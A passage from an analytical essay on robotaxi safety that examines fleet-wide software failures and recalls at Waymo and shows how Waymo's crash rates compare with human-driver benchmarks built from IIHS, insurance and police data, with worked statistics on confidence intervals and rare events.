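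The cars stalled when the city most needed clear streets. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, against six on the Saturday before. Emergency calls were about 40% above average. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo later told a city hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed the hotline. Independent breakdowns would have been spread over the year, and few would have coincided with a fire.

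### One correction for every vehicle

Sharing software also has a large advantage, because a developer that finds a fault in one car can fix it in all of them. Waymo decided on its school-bus fix on 30 October 2025 and had installed it in every affected vehicle by 17 November. The construction-zone update reached the whole fleet in two weeks in June 2026.

No licensing system can correct all human drivers at once. When one driver learns from a mistake not to swerve round debris, other drivers don't gain that lesson. When Britain changed its driving test in November 2025, the change applied only to people who had not yet passed.

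Suppose a fault causes one crash every 10 million miles in a fleet that drives four million miles a week. If nobody fixed it, it would cause about 21 crashes a year. If the developer removes it three weeks after the first crash, the expected total is 2.2 crashes, the first plus 1.2 during those three weeks. When failures repeat, a shared flaw can therefore do less total harm than the scattered faults of 4,000 people, which someone would have to correct one person at a time.

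This works only if the developer notices the first case and the fix succeeds. Neither recall is reassuring about the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA's open query about whether the school-bus update worked covers 2,895 vehicles, so if the update was inadequate, it was inadequate in all of them.

Roadworks were a problem again in the autumn. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of Waymo's filings with NHTSA in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026. Waymo then narrowed where its cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred Waymo from its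 freeways, and that Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed a new recall before it had a finished remedy. The events caused no collisions or injuries. It is unclear whether the June update had failed or a different fault had the same result.

An update can also spread a fault to the whole fleet, as the August 2025 release did with the school-bus problem, which a later update fixed. A correction comes too late for cars that have already failed together, so in the example with 40 crashes on one day, the developer could only prevent similar crashes later.

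When a repair isn't ready, a developer can still keep every car away from the hazard. In April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for a lane that might be impassable on faster roads. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) dates the incident to 20 April, and NHTSA records that every affected vehicle had tighter weather limits and new maps by that date, while the permanent remedy was still in development. A state has no comparable way to stop thousands of people from driving into floods.

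The other November recall, filed at the same time, began with a single collision. In May, a police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped. When passing vehicles then hid the officer from its view, it set off and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that its software did not reliably retain an instruction once the person giving it was out of sight. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each recall covered all 4,488 driverless vehicles. Waymo had finished updating every car on 6 November, about six months after the collision, which was much slower than the school-bus fix.

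Regulators can also act on a whole fleet, but suspending several thousand robotaxis strands everyone who relies on them, whereas banning one bad driver inconveniences a household. A regulator may hesitate to suspend a fleet once enough people rely on it. California's freeway ban was narrower than the Cruise suspension, since Waymo could still carry passengers on other streets. Narrow bans like this are probably better when the fault is confined to one kind of road.

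### Errors that people share

Human drivers also fail together. Fog and ice raise the risk for everyone on the same road, and fog can cause pile-ups of dozens of cars. Drinking goes up on the same holidays, and many drivers began using phones at the wheel within a few years of each other. At the school bus in Austin where remote staff gave a Waymo the wrong answer, five other vehicles broke the same rule within moments.

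Weather usually multiplies a small risk, though, while a software flaw can raise the risk from almost nothing to something large in every car that meets the trigger. Suppose 4,000 human drivers have the same average risk as the fleet in the table, and one day in ten is icy and makes each of them five times as likely to crash as on other days. An icy day then brings an average of 0.14 crashes, and a day with 20 is still practically impossible. Ice would have to make one driver in a hundred crash to match the trigger in the table. People also respond to weather differently, with some slowing down and some staying at home, whereas none of the cars that meet the trigger is more cautious than the others.

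Real fleets fall somewhere between these two pictures. Cars running the same software still behave differently because each sees a slightly different scene, and most of Waymo's crossings at dark traffic lights went well. The cars that failed together stalled or drove into closed lanes, and the companies didn't report a cluster of crashes in any of these cases. The day with 40 crashes is therefore still hypothetical, and anyone who uses it to argue against automated vehicles should admit that.

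Some human errors are also easier to prepare for than a fleet-wide failure. Police can put more officers on the roads during holidays to deter drink-driving. Phone use is harder to deal with, because laws and campaigns change habits slowly and never reach everyone. Automated vehicles avoid both problems. A company can also take its whole fleet off the road, whereas San Francisco could only advise residents to stay at home during the power cut. Even so, reports of stuck cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

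States license people knowing that many of them make the same mistakes, so shared errors alone are no reason to deny a licence to an automated vehicle. But a fleet's shared errors could still be more severe than those of people. Their severity depends on the software and how many cars run it, and the record of human drivers doesn't cover either.

### Staged releases and rival suppliers

Developers can limit the effect of a shared flaw by installing new software in a few vehicles first and watching them before updating the rest. This works better for flaws that appear often. If 5% of a fleet runs a new version for four weeks, and the whole fleet drives four million miles a week, the updated vehicles cover 800,000 miles. A flaw that appears once every 100,000 miles will almost certainly show up in that distance, but one that appears once every 10 million miles has about an 8% chance of showing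 up.

Waymo did not catch the school-bus flaw before the software reached most of its fleet. The release was dated 20 August 2025 and reached most cars in mid-September, so some had probably run it for weeks by then. The first case that Waymo knows of came on 22 September.

Staging also slows repairs. In a letter quoted by School Bus Fleet, the Austin school district counted five violations after 5 November, the date Waymo wrote to assure it that updates were in place. Waymo's recall report shows that the rollout did not finish until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not yet have had the fix. Installing a fix on every car at once gets it to every school sooner, but risks spreading a new mistake just as fast.

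A regulator could apply the same idea to fleet size and cap the number of cars until the fleet's record justifies more. This would limit the harm on the worst possible day, for the reason given by the variance formula. But a small fleet can't reveal problems that come from size. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests early in its deployment and found that they worked well during smaller outages, but they failed when hundreds of cars needed answers on the same evening.

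Having several competing suppliers helps in a similar way. Suppose four companies run 1,000 vehicles each, and each company's software has a different, unrelated flaw with the same trigger rate as in the table. The expected number of crashes stays at 0.04 a day. Bad days come four times as often but bring about 10 crashes instead of 40, and the chance of 20 or more on a given day falls from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 60,000. Human drivers spread the risk much further, since each one is in effect a separate supplier.

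The calculation assumes that the four flaws are unrelated, but they may be related if the companies train on similar data, buy the same sensors or use the same phone networks. In a city-wide blackout, all four companies' cars would need help from their remote staff at the same time, so having competing companies helps least with service failures.

To address that kind of failure, San Francisco's agencies asked the utilities commission to work with the DMV on requiring each operator to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, test it with the city and update it as the fleet grows. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and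 a way to mark blacked-out areas for its cars. It told the utilities commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in that proceeding. The city is asking for much less than complete training data, because the plans would cover a short list of disasters that San Francisco already expects. No state requires such a plan from a person applying for a driving licence, since one stalled driver can't block a city.

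## Crash rates compared with those of human drivers

Whether or not the average driver is the right standard, a developer who wants to justify deployment by a crash rate below that of human drivers has to show that the rate is lower. Comparing crashes per mile is not enough, because robotaxi companies record every mile and nearly every minor collision, and nobody does this for human drivers.

### Building a human benchmark

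A human benchmark is the number of crashes human drivers have per mile on roads comparable to those the automated fleet uses. In the United States, the crash counts usually come from police reports and the mileage from government traffic estimates. In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo explain how the company calculates these benchmarks and describe several possible mistakes.

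Robotaxi crash rates should be compared with the number of crashed human-driven vehicles per mile, not the number of crashes. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes and divides by its own miles, whereas police record a collision between two human drivers as one crash with two crashed vehicles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would therefore crash 24% less often than human drivers, but comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make it seem to crash 32% more often.

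Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead if they ignore how much damage makes a crash reportable. Since 2021, NHTSA has required operators of automated vehicles to report their crashes under a Standing General Order, and until June 2025 any damage was enough. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only if someone is hurt or the damage passes a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo has reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

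Drivers also leave many crashes unreported, about 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes according to an NHTSA estimate used by Scanlon and colleagues. Researchers correct an injury crash rate for this by dividing it by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Damage-only rates are much harder to correct because estimates of underreporting differ so widely. A study that recorded people's everyday driving found that 84% of these crashes went unreported, which would mean multiplying the police figure by 6.25 rather than the 2.5 implied by NHTSA's estimate. Waymo (2025) called its benchmark for crashes with any damage the least trustworthy one available and stopped publishing the comparison, partly because NHTSA had also changed what companies must report.

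The human benchmark must also cover the kinds of roads the automated vehicles use. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, heavy lorries and motorcycles, and uses crashes and miles from the counties where its cars operate. Researchers must apply the same exclusions to crashes and miles, because dropping freeway crashes but keeping freeway miles would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

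Streets within a county differ as well. Robotaxis go where passengers want to go, which is often a dense district with more crashes per mile. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. If a robotaxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the fair comparison is with 5, because people who drove where the robotaxis drive would crash that often. In general,

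benchmark = the sum over all areas of (the fleet's share of miles in the area × the human crash rate in the area).

*Dynamic Benchmarks*, a paper from Waymo's researchers, describes this method, which the company applies to squares of about half a square mile. In data to July 2024, the weighting raised the human injury-crash benchmark across Waymo's cities by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. The weighting does not adjust for the time of day, because the traffic estimates are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low if robotaxis do more of their driving then than people do. It could also be too high if people in these cities have become safer drivers since 2022, because Waymo still builds on figures from Scanlon and colleagues, who used crashes from that year.

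### Rate ratios and confidence intervals

Researchers usually compare a fleet with its benchmark by a rate ratio. For a fleet with x crashes in m miles, and human drivers with y crashes in M miles,

rate ratio = (x ÷ m) ÷ (y ÷ M).

A ratio of 1 means that the fleet crashes as often as people, and 0.2 means that it crashes 80% less often. Crashes are partly a matter of luck, so researchers add a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true ratio 95% of the time. To a good approximation, its ends are the ratio divided by, and multiplied by,

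exp(1.96 × √(1/x + 1/y)).

Almost all of the uncertainty in the ratio of a fleet's crash rate to the human rate comes from the number of fleet crashes, because the number of human crashes is so large. If people crash 3 times per million miles and a fleet has had 9 crashes in 10 million miles, the ratio is 0.3, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.58. If the fleet continues at the same rate and has 900 crashes in a billion miles, the interval narrows to between 0.28 and 0.32.

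The confidence interval accounts only for chance. If the human benchmark is twice as high as it should be, driving more miles will make the ratio more precise, but it will still be wrong by a factor of two.

### Waymo's figures

Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, meaning miles with no human driver in the car, with or without a passenger. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares its crashes on ordinary streets with those of human drivers, regardless of who was at fault. The counts below follow from its percentages and its estimates of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

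| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% fewer |

The 95% figure is the most striking of these but also the least precise, because it is based on about three crashes. Its confidence interval is roughly 84% to 98% fewer crashes. Waymo takes the severity from police reports. If it has not obtained a report in time, it marks the severity as unknown and leaves the crash out of this category, so the count may rise later. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven far enough to compare them.

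The injury figure is steadier. It was also 82% in the two previous releases, which covered about 170 million and 220 million miles, although Waymo expanded its service area in between. The airbag figure is a useful check on the injury figure because Waymo does not correct the human airbag rate for under-reporting.

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
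| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |

Waymo's crash rate varies by less than a factor of two between cities, while the human benchmark varies by more than a factor of three. The differences between the percentages therefore come mostly from the benchmark. San Francisco accounts for about 54% of the injury crashes that Waymo estimates human drivers would have had, so a mistake in that city's benchmark would affect the overall result.

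Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear crashes the figures are 169 and 88, and these crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

### The count by IIHS

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, has checked Waymo's record by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint released in July, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of robotaxi crashes and asked which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police if the vehicle had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They did this instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

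Three researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates and reports of incidents on private land, cars that a person was driving, or events such as being hit by the arm of a parking gate. That left 736 crashes from all companies. They judged that 159 of these, or 22%, were definitely or possibly worth reporting, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars. For each judgement, at least two of the researchers had to agree, or all three discussed it.

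Teoh and colleagues took the distance the Waymo cars had driven, about 50 million miles, from Waymo's own publications. They compared the cars' crash rate with the rate of police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 |
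| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.03 |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 |

Overall, Waymo's cars crashed about 68% less often than people, a ratio of 0.32 with a confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For San Francisco the interval is about 0.44 to 0.96. The Austin result is very weak evidence because it rests on two crashes in about half a million miles, which give an interval of roughly 0.26 to 4.1. Waymo has since driven nearly 40 times as far there.

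The result depends on subjective judgements about short and often redacted descriptions that the companies wrote. Driverless Waymo cars had 372 crashes in the sample. The researchers were sure that 25 were worth reporting, thought that 39 might be, and rejected 308. Waymo would have needed about 203 crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have to have wrongly rejected 139 of the 308, or 45%. They also looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them in 16% of the crashes they had rejected, across all companies. Counting 16% of Waymo's 308 as well would raise its rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

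Teoh and colleagues also tested the common worry that cautious robotaxis brake unexpectedly and cause other drivers to run into them. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers, though the interval for the ratio (0.35 to 1.03) just includes no difference. They hit the vehicle in front 91% less often. The researchers thought the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

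### The disagreement over San Francisco

Waymo and IIHS agree that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but they disagree about how often human drivers crash in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the rate of 1.27 in the IIHS study. Under-reporting explains part of the gap, because Waymo's benchmark includes injury crashes that people don't report and the IIHS rate does not. Dividing the IIHS rates by 0.68 adjusts for this difference.

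| City | IIHS human injury-crash rate | After dividing by 0.68 | Waymo's benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

After the correction, the two sources agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles. The close match is probably partly luck, because the sources also define their areas differently and only Waymo weights by location, but it suggests that neither calculation is badly wrong for those cities. In San Francisco the sources still differ by a factor of 3.6.

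Most of that probably comes from the area. Teoh and colleagues used the census definition of San Francisco's urban area, which takes in Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's benchmark started from San Francisco County, the dense city at the tip of the peninsula, where its cars did nearly all their local driving during the period that IIHS studied. Waymo then weighted the benchmark towards the parts where its cars drive most. Over all its cities, weighting raised the injury benchmark by 29%. If the effect in San Francisco was similar, the steps look like this:

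| Step | Multiply by | Injury crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IIHS rate for the whole urban area | | 1.27 |
| Add crashes that people did not report | 1.47 | 1.87 |
| Weight by where Waymo drives | 1.29 | 2.41 |
| Remainder, mostly city against wider urban area | 2.8 | 6.71 |

The remainder also reflects smaller differences, such as the years covered. The split between weighting and area is uncertain because 29% is an average over several cities. Still, a factor of 2.8 between crowded city streets and a region full of suburbs is plausible.

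Waymo's benchmark is the better match for where its cars drove in those years. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers a larger area than Waymo's, but consider the comparison reasonable because people drive all over an urban area. People do, but a robotaxi that never left the city should not have to match the crash rate of quiet streets across the bay.

The IIHS figures for San Francisco probably also make Waymo look worse than it was. Injury crashes account for 53% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the San Francisco data, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Bay Area drivers are unlikely to be injured that much more often when they crash. Scanlon and colleagues report that some Californian police agencies pass on only some of their damage-only crashes to the state database, or none. Missing human crashes would explain much of why San Francisco's ratio for all police-reported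 crashes is as high as 0.65. For injury crashes alone, which the agencies must pass on, IIHS puts Waymo's rate in San Francisco at 0.31 per million miles and the human rate at 1.27, a ratio of 0.24.

A sceptic could still prefer the IIHS rates because Waymo did not calculate them. The table shows Waymo's 82% recalculated with those rates as the benchmark in the four cities that IIHS covered and Waymo's own benchmark in Atlanta.

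| Benchmark | Expected human injury crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo's 183 crashes are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| IIHS rates, corrected for under-reporting | 604 | 70% fewer |
| IIHS rates, uncorrected | 411 | 55% fewer |

The uncorrected row is unfair to Waymo because the company's 183 crashes include minor injuries that a human driver might not have reported to the police. Waymo's cars still do much better than human drivers in all three rows. The size of their advantage is much less certain than its existence. Waymo's benchmark implies that its cars have avoided 841 injury crashes, while the corrected IIHS rates imply about 420.

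### Cyclists

The two sources seem to contradict each other on cyclists. Waymo reports 9 injury crashes with cyclists against 65 expected, or 86% fewer. In the IIHS study the ratio for cyclists is 1.19, which means that Waymo's cars collided with cyclists slightly more often than human drivers did.

The IIHS ratio is based on only three crashes, and its interval of 0.38 to 3.69 is compatible with Waymo's cars being much better or much worse than human drivers. But chance can't fully explain why it contradicts Waymo's ratio of 0.14 (9 crashes against 65), because the interval for that ratio, about 0.07 to 0.27, does not overlap with the IIHS interval.

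The ratios differ mainly because the human benchmarks differ. Waymo's cars had 0.06 cyclist crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and about 0.03 in Waymo's longer record, an unsurprising difference when one figure comes from three crashes. The human benchmarks are 0.05 and 0.24 respectively, nearly five times apart. Robotaxis spend much of their time in central districts where many people cycle, while the IIHS rate covers whole urban areas, including suburbs with few cyclists. Waymo's benchmark also includes a correction for unreported injuries. Teoh and colleagues add that operators had to report any crash involving a cyclist, so their robotaxi data probably include very minor incidents that no human driver would have reported.

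The IIHS ratio is therefore weak evidence of a problem with cyclists, but Waymo's 86% figure depends heavily on how well its benchmark accounts for where cyclists are. At the lower IIHS benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 14 cyclist crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had 9, about a third fewer, and that difference could be due to chance.

### Empty cars and slow streets

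A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes, 31 were empty. Nobody reported an injury in 81% of the crashes with an empty Waymo car (25 of 31), compared with 55% of those with passengers in the Waymo car (18 of 33). Some of Waymo's lower injury rate therefore comes from having nobody on board rather than from better driving.

As a rough estimate, if the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the occupied cars' crashes did, about 29 crashes would have had a reported or suspected injury instead of 21, an increase of 38%. IIHS found that Waymo's injury-crash rate was 81% below that of human drivers. Raising Waymo's rate by 38% would leave it about 74% below, so empty cars explain only a small part of the difference. The airbag comparison supports this, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car,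 according to Waymo, and the comparison gives the same 82% as the injury comparison.

An empty car can reasonably be counted as a benefit, since nobody in it can be hurt. But a robotaxi that drives empty to its next passenger also adds traffic that would not exist if people drove themselves. At Waymo's ratio of 0.18 for injury crashes, a robotaxi would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased.

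Speed is harder to adjust for. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit above 45 mph, where a fifth of the human drivers' crashes happened. Slow streets have more junctions and pedestrians, and so more chances to crash, but the crashes are usually less severe. The difference in roads therefore probably improves Waymo's figures for serious injuries more than its figures for crashes of all kinds. Nobody can calculate the effect exactly, because neither Waymo nor the government publishes miles by speed limit. Waymo's weighting by location should remove some of the effect, since slow central streets count for more in the benchmark as well.

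None of these comparisons includes freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides separate human benchmarks for freeways, but Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to report a comparison. Its record on ordinary streets is therefore no evidence of how safely its cars drive on freeways, where they have driven into closed lanes. The crash record also leaves out failures that don't end in a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus or freezing at a traffic light that is out.

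### Insurance claims

Insurance claims can include crashes that nobody reported to the police, because people who are injured or whose cars are damaged have a financial reason to claim either way. The reinsurer Swiss Re has worked with Waymo on two comparisons of liability claims, which base the human rate on drivers in the same postal areas. Waymo says that over 3.8 million miles it had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims.

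The later comparison covers 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. It had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than people driving the latest generation of cars, which often have features such as automatic emergency braking.

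Waymo's vehicles are recent models with good brakes, unlike the average human-driven car, so the comparison with newer human-driven cars is fairer. The percentages imply that these newer cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the whole human fleet, so better cars account for only a little of Waymo's advantage.

Liability claims cover a narrower set of events than crash counts do, because they mostly follow crashes for which the insured driver was responsible. The IIHS found that Waymo's cars were seldom the main contributor, which may be why the claims studies show a larger reduction than the crash counts do. Claims may make Waymo look worse than it is if people are quicker to claim against a wealthy company than against a neighbour, or better if the company settles some complaints before they become claims. The later study covers less than a tenth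 of the miles that Waymo has now driven.

### Who supplies the evidence

Waymo's staff wrote most of the research on Waymo's crash rate, and Swiss Re did its studies in partnership with Waymo. Quartz reports that critics have therefore asked for more independent evaluation. IIHS is independent of Waymo, but it used Waymo's mileage and the operators' own incident descriptions. Operators can leave out information, as Cruise did after its crash in October 2023.

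Anyone can check some of Waymo's inputs. Its crash counts come from reports that federal law requires and NHTSA publishes, and its list of counted crashes and its mileage by small area can be downloaded. In October 2024 Waymo changed its methods, partly in response to two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse. It began to count crashes with injuries of unknown severity, which added four earlier crashes to its total and made its record look slightly worse. In the same release it introduced weighting by location, which raised the human benchmark and made Waymo look considerably better by comparison.

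Mileage is harder for outsiders to verify. But for Waymo's true injury-crash rate to equal its benchmark, the company would have to be overstating its miles more than fivefold. Even to equal the uncorrected IIHS rates, it would have to be overstating them more than twofold. Waymo operates thousands of visible vehicles, so an overstatement of either size would probably be noticed. The choice of benchmark deserves more scrutiny, because honest researchers can defend quite different figures, as the San Francisco comparison shows.

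Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said in a comment published by Waymo that the consistency of the results across locations strengthens the conclusions. Consistency is the best argument for accepting the general finding. The police-report, narrative and insurance methods are prone to different errors, yet all put Waymo's rate well below that of human drivers. Their shared weakness is that Waymo supplied the mileage for all of them.

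### Operators without published mileage

No federal rule requires operators to publish how far their vehicles drive, though Waymo does so voluntarily. Other operators release little or no mileage data, so although IIHS counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that might have been worth reporting to the police, it could not calculate a crash rate.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage data collected by California's regulators to compare robotaxi operators in San Francisco with human Uber drivers, who are a closer match to a robotaxi service than drivers in general. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, and Cruise's crashed considerably more often. The distances were short, about one million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. But the companies' results differed even though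 they ran the same sort of service in the same city, so a good record for one operator is poor evidence about another.

Researchers can compare the mix of crash types without mileage data, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that reports to NHTSA. If a fleet is especially good at avoiding one type of crash, that type will make up a smaller share of its crashes. In Waymo's figures, for example, intersection crashes make up 39% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 8% of Waymo's own. Comparing mixes can show which types of crash a fleet is relatively good at avoiding, but not whether the fleet is safe, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

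The IIHS data end in December 2024, before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, and both IIHS and Waymo studied only American cities. Waymo's low crash rate therefore can't be assumed to apply to Tesla or to the robotaxi fleets in China, which use different software, sensors and rules. Each would need its own benchmark, based on local crashes and miles driven, and the operator would have to disclose how many miles its vehicles had driven without a human who could intervene.

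Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every operator to report mileage by month and place, separately for driverless and supervised driving. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Mandatory reporting would cost operators very little, since they already record their mileage.

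It would not remove the circularity that Koopman and Wagner point out, because a new operator has no miles to report before its first driverless trip. Waymo says that it uses a safety case prepared before release to judge whether a version of its software is ready, and later checks that judgement against the comparison with human crash rates.

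## What crash statistics can show about rare events

No one can show that a training set covers every driving condition, so a developer with a good crash record might offer that record instead, since crashes can be counted. Waymo's cars, for example, have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. Regulators who care about harm may see little reason to ask what the training data contained.

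### What a crash rate already includes

A crash rate covers every situation the cars met, including those no engineer had thought of. An event that happens once in 10 million miles should have occurred about 27 times in Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles. If the cars handled many kinds of such events badly, the resulting injuries would be counted.

The crash count also includes crashes in situations the fleet had never met before. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of event that each happen once in a billion miles. Together they happen about once every million miles, so the fleet would have met about 271 such events, and about 238 would have been the first of their kind. The crash rate already reflects how the cars handled those 238. If roads, traffic and software stay the same, new kinds will come up no faster in the next 271 million miles than in the last. The past crash rate is then a fair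 guide to the future one, even though the fleet has never met about three-quarters of the 1,000 kinds.

Crash records can include situations that nobody thought to test, while scenario tests and simulators contain only what somebody put into them. Injury crashes are common enough to count, so for them the records are a good response to a demand for complete evaluation. They are a much weaker response for rare, deadly events.

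### Events that have not happened yet

A fleet that has never had a certain kind of crash may be good at avoiding it or may have been lucky. If the crash happens at random r times per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about

3 ÷ n.

For 271.3 million miles, the bound is 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the death rate on American roads in 2013 (1.09). A flaw that killed someone every 100 million miles on average would therefore roughly double the risk of death for a fleet that otherwise matched human drivers, and there would be a 7% chance that it had not yet killed anyone.

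The same reasoning applies to the 27 encounters with a once-in-10-million-miles event. If the cars got through all 27 without a crash, that would not show that they handle the event reliably, because software with a 10% chance of crashing in each encounter would still have a 6% chance of avoiding a crash in all 27.

The IIHS study shows why a count of zero fatal crashes can be weak evidence of safety. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would average 1.1 involvements in fatal crashes over 50 million miles.

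| Fleet's true fatal-crash rate | Expected in 50 million miles | Chance of seeing none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the human rate | 0.55 | 58% |
| The human rate | 1.1 | 33% |
| Twice the human rate | 2.2 | 11% |

A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would also have produced a count of zero a third of the time. The result is slightly more likely for a safer fleet, but it isn't enough to distinguish between the first two rows.

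Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, so a count of zero would now be substantial evidence of a lower rate. Waymo reports only a combined count of about three crashes with serious injury or death, so no more than about three can have been fatal, unless police reports are still missing. At the human rate, three or fewer fatal crashes would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The evidence on deaths is encouraging but still weak.

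The 3 ÷ n rule also assumes that miles are independent, so it overstates the evidence of safety when one trigger can affect the whole fleet at once. For example, half a million miles driven across a city on a calm day provide only one day's evidence about earthquakes.

### How many miles it takes to show a low death rate

Kalra and Paddock made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), they found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. This is the 3 ÷ n rule rearranged, since 3 ÷ 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 275 million miles.

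A fleet that drives that far will probably have some deaths, however, unless it is much safer than people. Kalra and Paddock therefore also considered a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one, which would need about 5 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. Luck alone could make a count of 43 too low by about 11, so the gap is only just large enough. In general, for a fleet whose rate is a fraction d below a human rate r,

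miles needed = 1.645² × (1 − d) ÷ (d² × r),

where 1.645 is the multiplier for 95% confidence in one direction. The formula gives very different answers for different kinds of harm. The injury rates below are the overall human benchmarks that Waymo uses.

| Outcome | Human rate | Miles needed with no such event | Miles needed if the fleet is 20% better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million | 14 million |
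| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million | 260 million |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million | 5 billion |

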